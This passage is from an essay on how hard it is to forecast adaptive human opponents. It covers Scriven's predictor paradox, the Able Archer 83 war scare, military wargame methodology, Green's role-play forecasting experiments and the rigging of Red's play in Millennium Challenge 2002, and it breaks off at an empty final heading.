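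By McLean and Pontiff's estimates, a pattern that had earned 10% a year would earn 7.4% in new data and 4.2% once investors could read about it. The first drop can happen without anyone reacting, because researchers who search through enough variables will find some that fitted the old data by luck. A weather modeller can make the same mistake. McLean and Pontiff treat this 26% drop as the most that luck could explain, and they attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who trade on the published research. They compared different periods instead of running an experiment, so other changes in the market may account for some of that difference.

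The patterns weakened but did not disappear. McLean and Pontiff found that the decline after publication was larger for variables that had looked most profitable, and that returns were higher in portfolios concentrated in shares that are risky or hard to trade. This fits with investors trading on a pattern only until the remaining gain no longer covers their costs. They trade for profit, not to prove the researcher wrong, so they have a reason to stop halfway that the commander lacks.

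### Secret forecasts

A planner can try to avoid this by keeping the forecast secret, but acting on a forecast may reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver because of his terrible record. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, so he drives more carefully and doesn't have one.

Scriven's main argument concerns forecasts that the planner never reveals. He imagined a predictor and a chooser who wants to do something the predictor did not expect. The chooser must value the surprise more than the difference between his best and worst options, so that he will give up even his best option for it. He also knows everything the predictor knows about him, and can work out what follows from it before he has to choose.

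Suppose the predictor's information correctly implied that the chooser would choose the east. The chooser could work this out too and would then choose the west, making the prediction false. The information must therefore imply either a wrong prediction or none at all. Scriven concluded that even complete knowledge of psychology would not let psychologists predict everything other psychologists do. His predictor can fail despite knowing every fact about the chooser, whereas Foster and Young's players failed to predict each other because neither knew the other's tastes.

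The argument also applies to validation. Scriven imagined a mysterious instrument that makes accurate predictions throughout a trial period. Before the trial, nobody has grounds to trust it, so the chooser need not treat its readings as evidence. After a successful trial there are such grounds, and a chooser who knows the results and can get the readings has a prediction to defy. In Scriven's words, "The instrument, because it works, now must fail." A good record makes a weather model more trustworthy, but an opponent can also use a model's good record to learn which model to defeat.

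In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson argue that the proof relies on a hidden assumption that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. To predict the chooser, the predictor has to calculate what the chooser will calculate. The chooser has to repeat the predictor's calculation, so the more work one side does, the more the other has to do.

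Suppose the naval staff can do a million steps of calculation before Thursday and the commander can do ten million. He can reproduce the staff's reasoning and do the opposite of what it predicts, while the staff runs out of time and has to guess. If the staff has the ten million steps instead, it may be able to follow his reasoning to the end, while he runs out of time before he learns its prediction. Lewis and Richardson accept that any predictor could face a chooser who escapes prediction, and that any chooser could face a predictor who succeeds. Scriven needed a single chooser whom no predictor could predict. A chooser with no limit on his calculations would qualify, but if the predictor had no limit either, they might both calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think endless calculation is possible even in principle.

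Lewis and Richardson's reply removes the logical impossibility, but the planner still has a practical problem. Whether the staff can predict the commander depends on which of them knows more and can calculate further in the time available, and the staff may not know which one that is. Lewis and Richardson also set aside randomising, which requires almost no calculation. They agree that a chooser who uses a good random device is as unpredictable as the device.

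In practice the chooser also has to guess what the predictor knows, and Scriven pointed out that the chooser can overestimate this. If the staff has overlooked the commander's habit of attacking from the east, it may predict an attack from the west. A commander who assumes the staff has noticed the habit will attack from the west to avoid being predictable, and the staff's prediction will be correct because it overlooked the habit.

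Scriven also noticed that an opponent can make prediction less valuable by finding more options. In his example, the United States has enough missile defences to give one city a 75% chance of surviving an attack. If the Soviet Union is equally likely to attack either of two cities, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time. If the Soviet Union adds three cities to its list, the figure falls to 15%.

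### An exercise with an audience

Sometimes an opponent learns only that the other side is running a simulation. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the start of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies. The exercise, Able Archer 83, tested command posts and communications and was the last part of a larger series that had involved thousands of troops. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes the scenario. After proxy wars in the Middle East, Soviet forces invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then attack West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO fires nuclear weapons at cities in Eastern Europe, and when that fails to stop the advance, it launches an all-out attack.

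The Warsaw Pact was watching the exercise at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Soviet war plans often called for using exercises to conceal preparations for an attack, as Egypt had done in 1973, so Soviet leaders had reason to consider whether NATO might do the same.

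Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, recalled seeing urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November, and concluded that the KGB feared the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun. In 1990 a board that advised the US president on intelligence reported that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", but said that the depth of Soviet concern about the exercise itself was hard to gauge. Nate Jones later argued in a book that the Soviets were so worried that they prepared for a surprise attack. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, an article based on that book, suggests that the American general Leonard Perroots may have prevented an accidental war by not responding when Soviet forces went on alert.

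Miles thinks the war scare is a myth. He found that nearly all the evidence for it comes from Western sources and depends on Gordievsky's memory, and that nobody has found the telegram. Gordievsky and others linked the scare to Project RYaN, a Warsaw Pact programme meant to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Its planners wanted computers to combine signs such as full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. But a month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. The planners did not settle the list of 292 signs until 1986.

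Records from the time also suggest that those watching the exercise stayed calm. East German officers knew most of the scenario in advance, and reported that its nuclear part served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. The Soviet leadership discussed only domestic matters when it next met, on 15 November. Some Soviet air bases and missile sites did raise their alert level, but the Warsaw Pact ended the alert on 9 November, which Miles identifies as the day the scenario moved to nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared that the exercise concealed a nuclear attack would hardly have ended the alert that day.

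Miles's case is stronger but incomplete. Scholars have never had general access to the KGB's archives, and he relies partly on interviews that Soviet officials gave years later, when they had little reason to admit to panic. The documents and the timing of the alert don't have that weakness.

The Warsaw Pact also had better evidence than the exercise itself. East Germany had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. A Soviet general said his side monitored the signals NATO used to test its nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real order to fire. NATO would have struggled to fake all of this at once. An opponent without such sources might have reacted more dangerously to the same exercise.

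Being watched affected the simulation in less dramatic ways. The Warsaw Pact could see how NATO planned to make and transmit its decisions, which could help an opponent anticipate them. Being watched also changed who took part. The US National Security Council knew that the Soviets were on edge, so it kept President Reagan, the vice president and the country's most senior officers out of Able Archer 83 to show that it was only a rehearsal. As a result, NATO practised consultation at the highest levels of government, which Czechoslovak intelligence listed among the exercise's aims, without the people who would have had to make the decisions.

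## Wargames with a human in the enemy's seat

In Able Archer 83, NATO's staffs practised against Soviet forces that followed a scenario written in advance. A wargame can instead give the enemy's forces to a person who wants to win. He can react to the plan, set traps, learn from the first few moves and guess what the planner expects, so he has all four abilities that make an opponent hard to simulate. But he may not do what the real enemy would do.

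The US Naval War College has used two-sided games since the late 1880s, when William McCarty Little, a retired naval officer, joined its faculty. Brightman and Dewey's *Trends in Modern War Gaming* opens its account of his work with a line about the value of "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room" waiting to exploit every mistake.

### How a game runs

A typical wargame has three groups of people. Blue usually plays the sponsor's own side, Red plays the enemy, and Control runs the game. Each turn, Blue and Red use what they know to decide what their forces will do, then give their orders to Control. Control adjudicates, which means deciding what each move achieves, and tells each team what its own scouts and radar would have picked up.

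The naval staff might test its plan for the harbour with a game in which Blue puts most of its destroyers in the east and hides the rest behind an island. Red sees only the eastern destroyers and sends a fishing boat west to look around. Control rules that Blue has noticed the boat but doesn't know who sent it. Blue must decide whether to move the hidden destroyers, and Red must decide what to conclude if the boat doesn't come back. To keep such secrets, McCarty Little used screens that limited each player's view of the board to roughly what he could have seen at sea. He also recorded the ships' positions in detail after each move so that players could study their decisions later.

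Control can adjudicate by rules or by judgment. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls a game "rigidly assessed" if fixed rules settle every movement, detection and fight, usually with the help of tables and dice. Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, thinks that if the rules represent war well, analysts can work back from the result to the decisions that produced it. But players can do only what the rules provide for, so Red can't, for example, sink an old freighter across the harbour mouth unless the rules cover it.

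In a freely assessed game, the players, including Red, plan more or less as they would in a real campaign, and umpires decide what happens. But the result depends on the umpires' opinions and the sponsor's needs. If the sponsor wants to practise evacuating a harbour on the second afternoon, Control may decide that the harbour must be burning by noon, and then invent battle losses to explain it. Rubel thinks such a game can still expose faults in a plan, but can't show "who would win".

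Dice add another problem. Rubel describes a board game in which a small Red force scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die. It rolled five hits in a row, a chance of 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, and wrecked a larger Blue fleet. A Blue player complained that this was a dice game and not a capabilities game. Over a thousand games, the result would have stood out as rare, but people play most wargames only once. Some designers replace the dice with tables that always give the same result for the same ratio of forces. This removes the luck, but the outcome depends even more on whether the tables are right.

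### The base of sand

Armies and navies can test much of what goes into those tables. A navy can measure how often a missile hits by firing it at old hulks. But even a hit rate may depend partly on the enemy's behaviour, which a test against a hulk doesn't measure. In Rubel's example, an anti-ship missile works mechanically about 99% of the time but has only an 80% chance of hitting, because of things like operator error and brilliant manoeuvring by the target.

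The enemy's decisions matter even more in a large battle. In 1916 Frederick Lanchester proposed that, under aimed fire, each side loses forces at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If both sides' weapons are equally good, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant. So if 1,000 Blue tanks meet 800 Red ones and fight to the end, Blue wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 tanks left.

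Suppose the Red commander instead catches the same Blue tanks on the march, in two separate groups of 500. After destroying the first group, he has √(800² − 500²), or about 624, tanks left. After destroying the second, he has √(390,000 − 250,000), or about 374. The tanks and the equation are the same in both battles, so Blue could not know which one it was going to fight even if it measured every gun perfectly on a firing range.

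In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), Davis, an analyst at RAND, and Blumenthal, a consultant to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, made a similar complaint to the US Department of Defense. They objected that ground-combat simulations typically calculated losses in great detail but reduced tactics, strategy and command to stereotypes buried in the data. Wargames in major exercises limited the speed of a Soviet attack to what Western officers found plausible, although the Soviet army aimed to move faster. Officers also drew the false lesson that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models understated the effects of surprise and manoeuvre. In November 1990, when the United States was considering a ground offensive against Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

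Some of these faults came from ordinary neglect. Davis and Blumenthal complained that little money went into collecting data about combat, and that military organisations might accept a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one. Others had made similar complaints earlier. In 1975 John Stockfish, quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), wanted talent moved from building models to empirical work, including operational testing. In 1980 GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, called the scientific understanding of conventional war "relatively primitive".

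Davis and Blumenthal thought a firmer foundation was feasible but extremely hard to build. More historical research and field tests would help, but some uncertainty would remain. They noted that the raw ratio of forces had historically borne no relationship to who won. A pattern appears when analysts adjust the numbers for things like terrain, preparation and training, but they may not know some of those values before the battle, so a model can be more useful for describing a battle afterwards than for predicting it. They doubted whether "validation" was the right word for combat models, because it suggests too much certainty. Tests on a firing range can provide hit rates for the next war but not the next enemy's choices, and records of old wars show only what earlier enemies chose.

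The argument continued for decades. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver later wrote in *Combat Modeling Issues* that discussions about how to design new combat models had not converged. In 2018 three analysts published an article partly to rebut criticism by The Dupuy Institute.

A human Red player doesn't have to follow the stereotypes in a database, but he may bring his own. If a Western officer playing the Soviet commander believes that no sensible army advances that fast, he will cap the Soviet advance at the same speed as the software does.

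### What one game can show

The economist Thomas Schelling thought games could do one thing that analysis could not, which was to raise possibilities the analyst would never think of. However rigorous or imaginative, an analyst cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", he wrote in a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things that* (2020). He agreed that games also motivate people and let them criticise their own side's policies while playing someone else, but he saw no reason in principle why analysts couldn't reach the same insights without a game.

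A colleague could add to the analyst's list without playing a game. But some surprises appear only after several moves. If each side has ten options per turn, there are 100 combinations in one turn and 100⁵, or ten billion, possible sequences in five, too many for anyone to examine. Two teams play out only one sequence, but they choose it by trying to beat each other, and it may lead to a situation that neither would have thought to examine.

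One game is enough to show that a plan has a flaw. If Red sinks Blue's fuel tankers because they had no escort, Blue can confirm the mistake from its own orders, no matter who played Red. One real game that Rubel describes showed that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault in that scenario. In another, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. But a hundred games without a disaster would not prove a plan sound, because the real enemy may think of something that no Red player did.

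Most of what people learn from a game is less certain. Rubel calls it "indicative", meaning that a game can suggest what is possible and what might cause what, but someone still has to judge whether that is right. He contrasts this with physicists' simulations of subatomic particles, which deserve more confidence because their uncertainty is at most statistical. War also involves opponents who make choices, and some parts of the problem are too poorly understood to define properly.

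Games can also show how their players reason, which sometimes surprises the people running them. In an interview archived by WGBH, a participant in early American crisis games recalled expecting it to be easy to devise situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The participant's first game therefore focused on the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, but nothing much ever happened there, even after many games.

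Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, argues that wargames can test hypotheses as well as suggest them. Rubel accepts something close to this for questions about how a staff shares information and gives orders. The players really do these things during a game, so researchers can run a simple game many times and treat the results as experimental data, with the players as subjects. Repeating a game doesn't provide the same kind of data on what a particular enemy commander would do, because that commander isn't one of the players.

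### Why counting wins does not give the odds

Rubel describes a large military organisation that pooled the findings of many games and gave more weight to those that came up more often. The findings were mostly comments by senior experts, who tended to attend one game after another, so the organisation could count one person's opinion several times. Counting what happened in the games can be just as misleading. In Rubel's hypothetical example, several ships of a new type sink in two different games. The first game was meant to test the ship's defences. In the second, the umpires sank some of the ships so that the staff could practise handling reports of losses.

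Players also take more risks than real commanders, according to Rubel, partly because nobody dies and partly because they don't need to save forces for after the game. Blue players in Cold War games often lost their amphibious ships by leaving them in exposed positions. The nuclear crisis games suggest that players can be more cautious than designers expect, so analysts can't correct for players' attitudes to risk with a single adjustment. Control may also forbid some of Red's best moves, a complaint that made Millennium Challenge 2002 notorious. Rubel warns that frustrated Red players may then stop trying.

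Even a lopsided win can result from how a game is set up. The Naval War College's Global War Game in 2000 began on the brink of war, and Blue had to act quickly to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leaders, and the game's directors pressed them to decide fast. Blue struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the official assessment praised the speed that computer networks had given its commanders. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the simulated national leadership was too unrealistic for the game to support that assessment.

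Repeating a wargame more times would only reduce the effect of luck. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 22 times. Suppose Blue had held the island in a hypothetical 15 of those games, or 68%. The margin of error for Blue's chances would be about 20 percentage points either way. A thousand games would cut it to about 3 points, but they would still only measure how those players did under those rules.

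Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, points out that the CSIS scenario assumed that China had committed to invading and that the United States had decided to intervene. No number of games could therefore show how likely either decision was. Heath thinks that such games are useful for military questions, such as how many munitions to store, but that political choices depend on economic and diplomatic pressures that the scenario mostly leaves out. He recommends using the record of past wars between great powers to represent those pressures, and admits that the result would be crude. It could also mislead, because today's leaders may have read the same history and drawn their own lessons from it.

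### Role-players against experts

Researchers can check how often role-players make the same choices as the real parties, at least in civilian disputes. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of predicting decisions in six real conflicts. Some people read a description of a conflict and used their own judgment. Game theorists read the same material and could apply their theory. Others role-played the people involved.

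Each role-player read a description of one role and then a description of the dispute. In the two conflicts for which Green ran the role-plays himself, the players wore name badges, met in groups and negotiated, usually for up to an hour. They then recorded what they had decided, or what they thought they would have decided with more time. For the other four conflicts, Green used role-play results that J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues had collected. Across all six conflicts, 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, and 290 people using unaided judgment produced 207. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, and the 21 who took part made 99 forecasts.

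All the forecasters chose from a list of possible decisions. The table shows the share who picked the actual decision and the share expected from random guessing.

| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer's proposal to share distribution | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
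| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's policy on one of its drugs | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses and managers, over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgment comes almost entirely from the drug company conflict, where they did best. Without it, they average 28%, the same as random guessing and only about one point more than unaided judgment, while the role-players still average 61%. The company's board was in conflict with the consumers who used the drug, but nobody played the consumers, so this was the only one of the six conflicts in which the decision-makers faced no opponent in the room.

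Green wondered whether his choice of conflicts had put the game theorists at a disadvantage, so he added three of the types they preferred. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports results for these three conflicts and five from earlier research. The role-players were right 62% of the time, the game theorists 31% and students using unaided judgment 32%. The follow-up had only 105 role-play forecasts in total, while the drug company conflict alone had 83 in the first study. If Green carried over all the old forecasts for the conflicts he kept, he must have dropped the drug company conflict, which would explain why the game theorists lost their lead over the students.

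Armstrong (2001) explains in *Role Playing* why acting out a dispute might work better than thinking about it. To predict a negotiation, an expert has to work out one side's offer, the other's answer, the reply to that answer, and so on, and each step adds uncertainty. Role-players don't have to foresee these steps because they make the offers and respond to each other.

The list of possible decisions made the task easier for everyone. It always included the right answer, and Green's role-players knew that their agreement would have to match one of the options. A naval staff has no list of the enemy's possible moves, and Schelling argued that nobody can write a complete one. Armstrong recommends leaving the choice open when the possible decisions are not obvious, because a list might leave out the right one. Green's averages show that role-players are good at choosing among known options,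 but not that they can discover an option nobody has listed.

Most of the role-players were university students with no special knowledge of the disputes. Their success suggests that people's positions in a conflict can determine much of what they do, regardless of who they are. Ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators, role-played the nurses' dispute in two groups. Neither group reached an agreement in ninety minutes, but both correctly predicted the actual agreement. Armstrong also cites a review that found similar results from experts and novices in political role-plays. Still, a student can probably imagine being an angry nurse more easily than being a foreign general, whose training and fears the student does not share.

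The set of conflicts is also small. Green reports that the role-players' advantage over the game theorists was far too large to be luck, but his test treats all the forecasts as independent, even when dozens of them concern the same dispute. If we count each conflict only once, the role-players beat the game theorists in five out of six. If the two methods were equally good, the role-players would do at least that well about 11% of the time. They beat unaided judgment in all six, which would happen by luck less than 2% of the time.

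Armstrong warned in 2001 that researchers who study past events may pick cases with surprising outcomes, and so make experts look worse than they are. Green added types of conflict that game theorists prefer, but this answers the warning only in part, because the outcomes could still have been unusual. Armstrong also found that role-playing lost its advantage when many parties were involved. Between 1936 and 1984, a mock convention at an American university picked the right presidential nominee eight times out of twelve, the same as the opinion polls.

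Armstrong is more willing than Rubel to treat counts as probabilities. If four out of five role-plays end in a strike, he would predict an 80% chance of a strike. He recommends about ten sessions, using two descriptions of the dispute to see whether the wording affects the result. In Green's first study, role-players' most common choice matched the real decision in five of the six conflicts. That supports using role-play to pick the most likely decision, but six conflicts are far too few to show whether 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time.

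Green's role-players were predicting decisions that other people had already made, so none of the real parties knew about the forecasts. The experiments therefore test whether role-play can reproduce how two sides react to each other, but not what happens when one side learns what the other's role-play predicted.

Green's 2002 paper opens with a role-play forecast at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. The company had its executives play the managers of its competitors before a new market structure took effect in 1999. The players behaved so differently from how the executives thought the market should work that the company dismissed the result. One of its managers later told Green that the role-play "had already foretold the future".

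### The Pacific war as a test

Between the world wars, officers at the Naval War College repeatedly played a war against Japan, as part of studies and exercises linked to the US Navy's War Plan Orange. The plan required the fleet to get from Hawaii to the Philippines, then under American control. Rubel writes that the games repeatedly showed the fleet would need bases on the way, in the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands. Supporters of sailing straight across remained influential until the mid-1930s. During the war, American forces took islands in the Marshalls and Marianas before they returned to the Philippines.

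This was a success for the games, but it depended mostly on distance, fuel and repairs. Japan could make the voyage more dangerous, but the distance was fixed. A good Red player helped show what would happen to a fleet that arrived short of supplies, and he didn't have to think exactly like a Japanese admiral to do it.

Admiral Chester Nimitz famously praised the games. Murphy reports his remark that nothing in the Pacific war had come as a surprise except the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed their planes into ships late in the war. Murphy considers this only slightly exaggerated. Brightman and Dewey say people have misunderstood Nimitz's praise ever since he gave it in 1960. They think the games were valuable because officers from different parts of the forces had thought through the problems together, not because the games predicted what Japan would do.

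Nimitz's remark fits that reading. Suppose twenty years of games had produced 500 different Japanese moves, and Japan later made 50 of them. None of the 50 would surprise an officer who had played all the games, but he could not have said beforehand which 50 to expect. Nimitz was also looking back after a victory, when people find it easier to remember the moves that came true than the ones that didn't. Such preparation is still valuable, because a commander who has already thought about a move can respond faster. The kamikazes are also the kind of exception one would expect from Schelling's argument. The tactic had apparently not occurred to the players, and Japan adopted it only after years of fighting had changed its position.

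Much can depend on what planners do with a wargame's result. In 1942, before the attack on Midway, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet played through its plan. When American bombers from the island sank a Japanese carrier in the game, the umpires put it back in play. Historians have often cited this as a sign of overconfidence, but Rubel defends the umpires because the hit came from a very unlikely roll of the dice for a type of bomber that had rarely hit ships.

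He is more critical of how the planners handled a question someone asked during the game, about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding Midway. The plan relied on surprise, and there was no time to write another, so the planners seem to have ignored the question. They could have ordered more searches to the northeast, where American carriers were waiting in the actual battle, without changing anything else in the plan, but they didn't.

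## Red teams and the limits placed on them

Someone at the Japanese wargame asked the right question about the American carriers, but the planners had no time to deal with it. Armed forces set up red teams partly so that it is someone's job to press such questions. A red team is a group told to think and act as the opponent to find flaws in a plan. Sandoz (2001), in *Red Teaming*, describes it as an adaptive adversary that should act on the opponent's own beliefs and view of the world. He had led the red team in the first experiment of US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that worked out how the army, navy, air force and marines could fight together.

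People also use the term for a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan without playing anyone. Suppose the naval staff asks for both. The devil's advocate reads the harbour plan and points out that the eastern destroyers have fuel for only two days. The red team takes over the commander's forces and looks for a way to sink the destroyers. Adding a tanker to the plan answers the devil's advocate's objection, but the red team may now attack the tanker. A player with a script would attack from the east at nine o'clock whether the tanker was there or not. A scripted attack is good enough for teaching gunners to shoot, but the staff can't learn from it how the commander might respond to its plan. Wargamers call a red team's freedom to choose its own moves "free play". According to Slate, more war games follow a script than allow free play.

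A red team can still fail because its members think like their own side, or because the sponsor won't let them use their ideas. Both problems arose in Millennium Challenge 2002, a 13,500-person exercise that Joint Forces Command spent two years and $250 million preparing.

### Mirror-imaging

Planners mirror-image an opponent when they assume he would do what they would do in his place. Sandoz gives an example from the Kosovo war of 1999 of what they can miss. Serb forces used their air defences only occasionally. A radar reveals its position when it transmits, so this limited use kept NATO from finding and destroying all the radars, and NATO aircraft had to stay at heights from which they bombed less accurately. A NATO officer playing the Serbs might have switched every radar on, because his own air force would have fought for control of the sky.

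In Millennium Challenge, the controllers mirror-imaged. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the enemy side. In Van Riper (2002), *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, he describes how some of Control's staff used a computer model to estimate the damage Blue's bombing had done to Red's communications. They assumed Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper had expected Blue to listen in, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio to launch planes. Control saw its mistake only after detailed briefings. An imaginative red team can therefore lose its advantage if the people who judge the effects of its moves are less imaginative.

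A retired officer who had played against Van Riper, quoted by Slate, complained that Van Riper had made himself an expert in playing Red and was obnoxious about it. But Van Riper was an American general too, and a good Red player may invent moves that the real enemy would never consider. This is a bigger problem when the sponsor wants to predict what a particular enemy will do than when it wants to find a plan's weaknesses.

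### The strike on the fleet

Van Riper signed his report on 12 August 2002, three days before the exercise ended. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the journalist Nate Jones asked for its release in 2013, and the Pentagon declassified part of it after eleven years and a review by five agencies. The report is one side's account, but Van Riper wrote it before the dispute reached the newspapers. He rated how badly most of the restrictions he listed would affect the conclusions, and he called several minor.

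The scenario was set in 2007. A rogue general, played by Van Riper, controlled the south of a Gulf state, and Blue was an American task force sent to deal with him. Joint Forces Command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a way of fighting meant to achieve in weeks what used to take months. This approach relied on operational net assessment, a method of pooling intelligence to predict how the enemy would react to each attack.

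The restrictions began before the first day of play. Blue's ships and advance forces moved into the Gulf during a 17-day gap when Red could not interfere. Van Riper had wanted to lay mines and fire missiles from unidentified merchant ships, but Control didn't want to reopen Blue's orders. Control then barred Red from starting any significant offensive action between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, except in response to Blue. Control said Blue had too few staff and computer operators to play around the clock, but a commander attacking a stronger fleet might well have chosen to do so at night.

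Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that neither side could attack at night. Van Riper's report describes the original rule as a limit on Red alone. Both descriptions may be partly right, because the controllers changed the rule twice. In the 28 July version, they told Red that Blue's ships would not move at night. In the 29 July version, both sides could move their land forces, but only Blue could start a fight.

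Red's general had meanwhile received an ultimatum that expired on the morning of 27 July. He had tried twice to open talks, without success, and a second group of amphibious ships had just entered the Gulf. Van Riper decided that the general had no option but to strike first. According to Zenko, Red fired missiles from launchers on land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. The missiles overwhelmed the fleet's defences within about ten minutes, and Blue lost 19 ships, including its aircraft carrier.

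A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface ships reviewed the hits and judged what each would have done. His list of losses included major warships and amphibious ships, but Control allowed only four losses, none of either type. Van Riper's table of the fleet includes several ships that the officer considered out of action and Control ruled fully operational. Van Riper says Control had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships that Blue needed to continue the exercise. The officer later learned that a fault in the simulation had stopped Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. He removed every hit by an air-launched missile, and the result changed by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

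Blue had some warning. On 15 July its intelligence summary noted that Red was practising flights over water consistent with a simultaneous missile attack on an important American ship. On 26 July Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and Blue did not react. William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, and Dean Cash, its director of experiments, discussed the strike with reporters that September in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Cash said he could see the attack coming because he watched both sides. He said Blue's commander sensed it, but Blue's staff had no idea. He conceded that operational net assessment had failed.

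### After 29 July

Blue still had to carry out air and sea landings with real troops and aircraft, but Red's air defences and coastal missiles made the landings too dangerous. On 29 July the exercise director, Brigadier General James Smith, began sending instructions on Red's forces directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. According to an Army Times article quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), this worked because the chief of staff was a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command and Smith was his boss outside the game. Van Riper stepped down as commander, partly so that his chief of staff would not have to choose between him and Smith.

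In one message that Van Riper copied into his report, Control told Red's crews to switch on their radars and absorb the expected American strikes, so as to open a corridor for the landings. If that didn't work, they were to switch off the remaining radars. Three years earlier, the Serbs had preserved many of their air defences by not exposing their radars in this way. A second message describes adjusting numbers to set the ratio of forces at one objective, while leaving the troops at the seaborne landing's objective where they were. Van Riper wrote that from that day Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy".

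The table shows some of Control's other decisions and the reasons that Van Riper says he heard for them.

| Date | What Control did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Refused to let terrorists shoot down an airliner working for Blue | The computer running Blue's deployment had too little spare memory for a change |
| 29 July | Refused to let Red use nerve gas if Blue invaded | It did not fit the character of Red's general |
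| 1 August | Refused again | Blue's reply would have needed a higher level of secrecy than the exercise had |
| 5 August | Had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| 5–9 August | Set the location of Red's general each day until Blue killed him | Blue's sensors could not find him |

Blue's successes in these cases are not evidence that its methods work. If Control switches off the air defences, the landing will succeed whether the plan is good or bad. Once Control began supplying the address of Red's general, nobody could tell from the exercise whether Blue might have found him by better methods or might never have found him.

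### The organisers' case

Kernan defended himself by saying that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for a contest. The command had to examine eleven concepts, and Congress had ordered it to include live troops. American forces were also fighting in Afghanistan, so the services could spare some equipment only briefly. The transport aircraft for the landings were available for 36 hours, and the whole exercise had about 17 days. If Red had contaminated a landing zone with chemicals in a real war, Kernan said, the troops would have waited or gone somewhere else. In the exercise they could do neither, so he barred Red from contaminating the landing zones.

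Kernan agreed with a reporter that restarting a game after one side loses its fleet is normal. The restart gave Blue a chance to improve, and Zenko writes that it applied what it had learned and fended off Red's later attacks. Another reason to continue was that Kernan's command had soldiers at Fort Bragg, marines off San Diego and an armoured force in the Californian desert waiting to take part.

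The case for changing Red's moves is harder to assess. Cash said his staff had spent some time creating the general's character, and that some of what Van Riper wanted to do didn't fit it. That is a legitimate complaint by Sandoz's standard, which is that a red team should stay true to the enemy it represents. But Van Riper says his official description of the enemy clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons against an invasion. The organisers also gave different reasons for the same refusal: the general's character on 29 July, secrecy on 1 August, and a shortage of time when Kernan spoke to reporters in September. All three may be true, but only the first concerns what a real enemy would do.

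Before the exercise, an AFCEA preview based on an interview with Smith described the scenario as "not scripted", and Kernan promised reporters free play in which Red could win. Afterwards Kernan wished he had not used the term "free play", because every exercise has limits on time, troops and space. He still insisted that nobody had decided the outcome in advance. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also denied that anyone had rigged the exercise.

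Joint Forces Command later conceded much of the point. The summary of its *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date. But Zenko found an admission in the 752-page report that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", which guaranteed Blue's victory. The public did not see the report for about a decade. It matches Van Riper's account on the main issue, and the command had no reason to exaggerate in his favour.

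### What the popular account gets wrong

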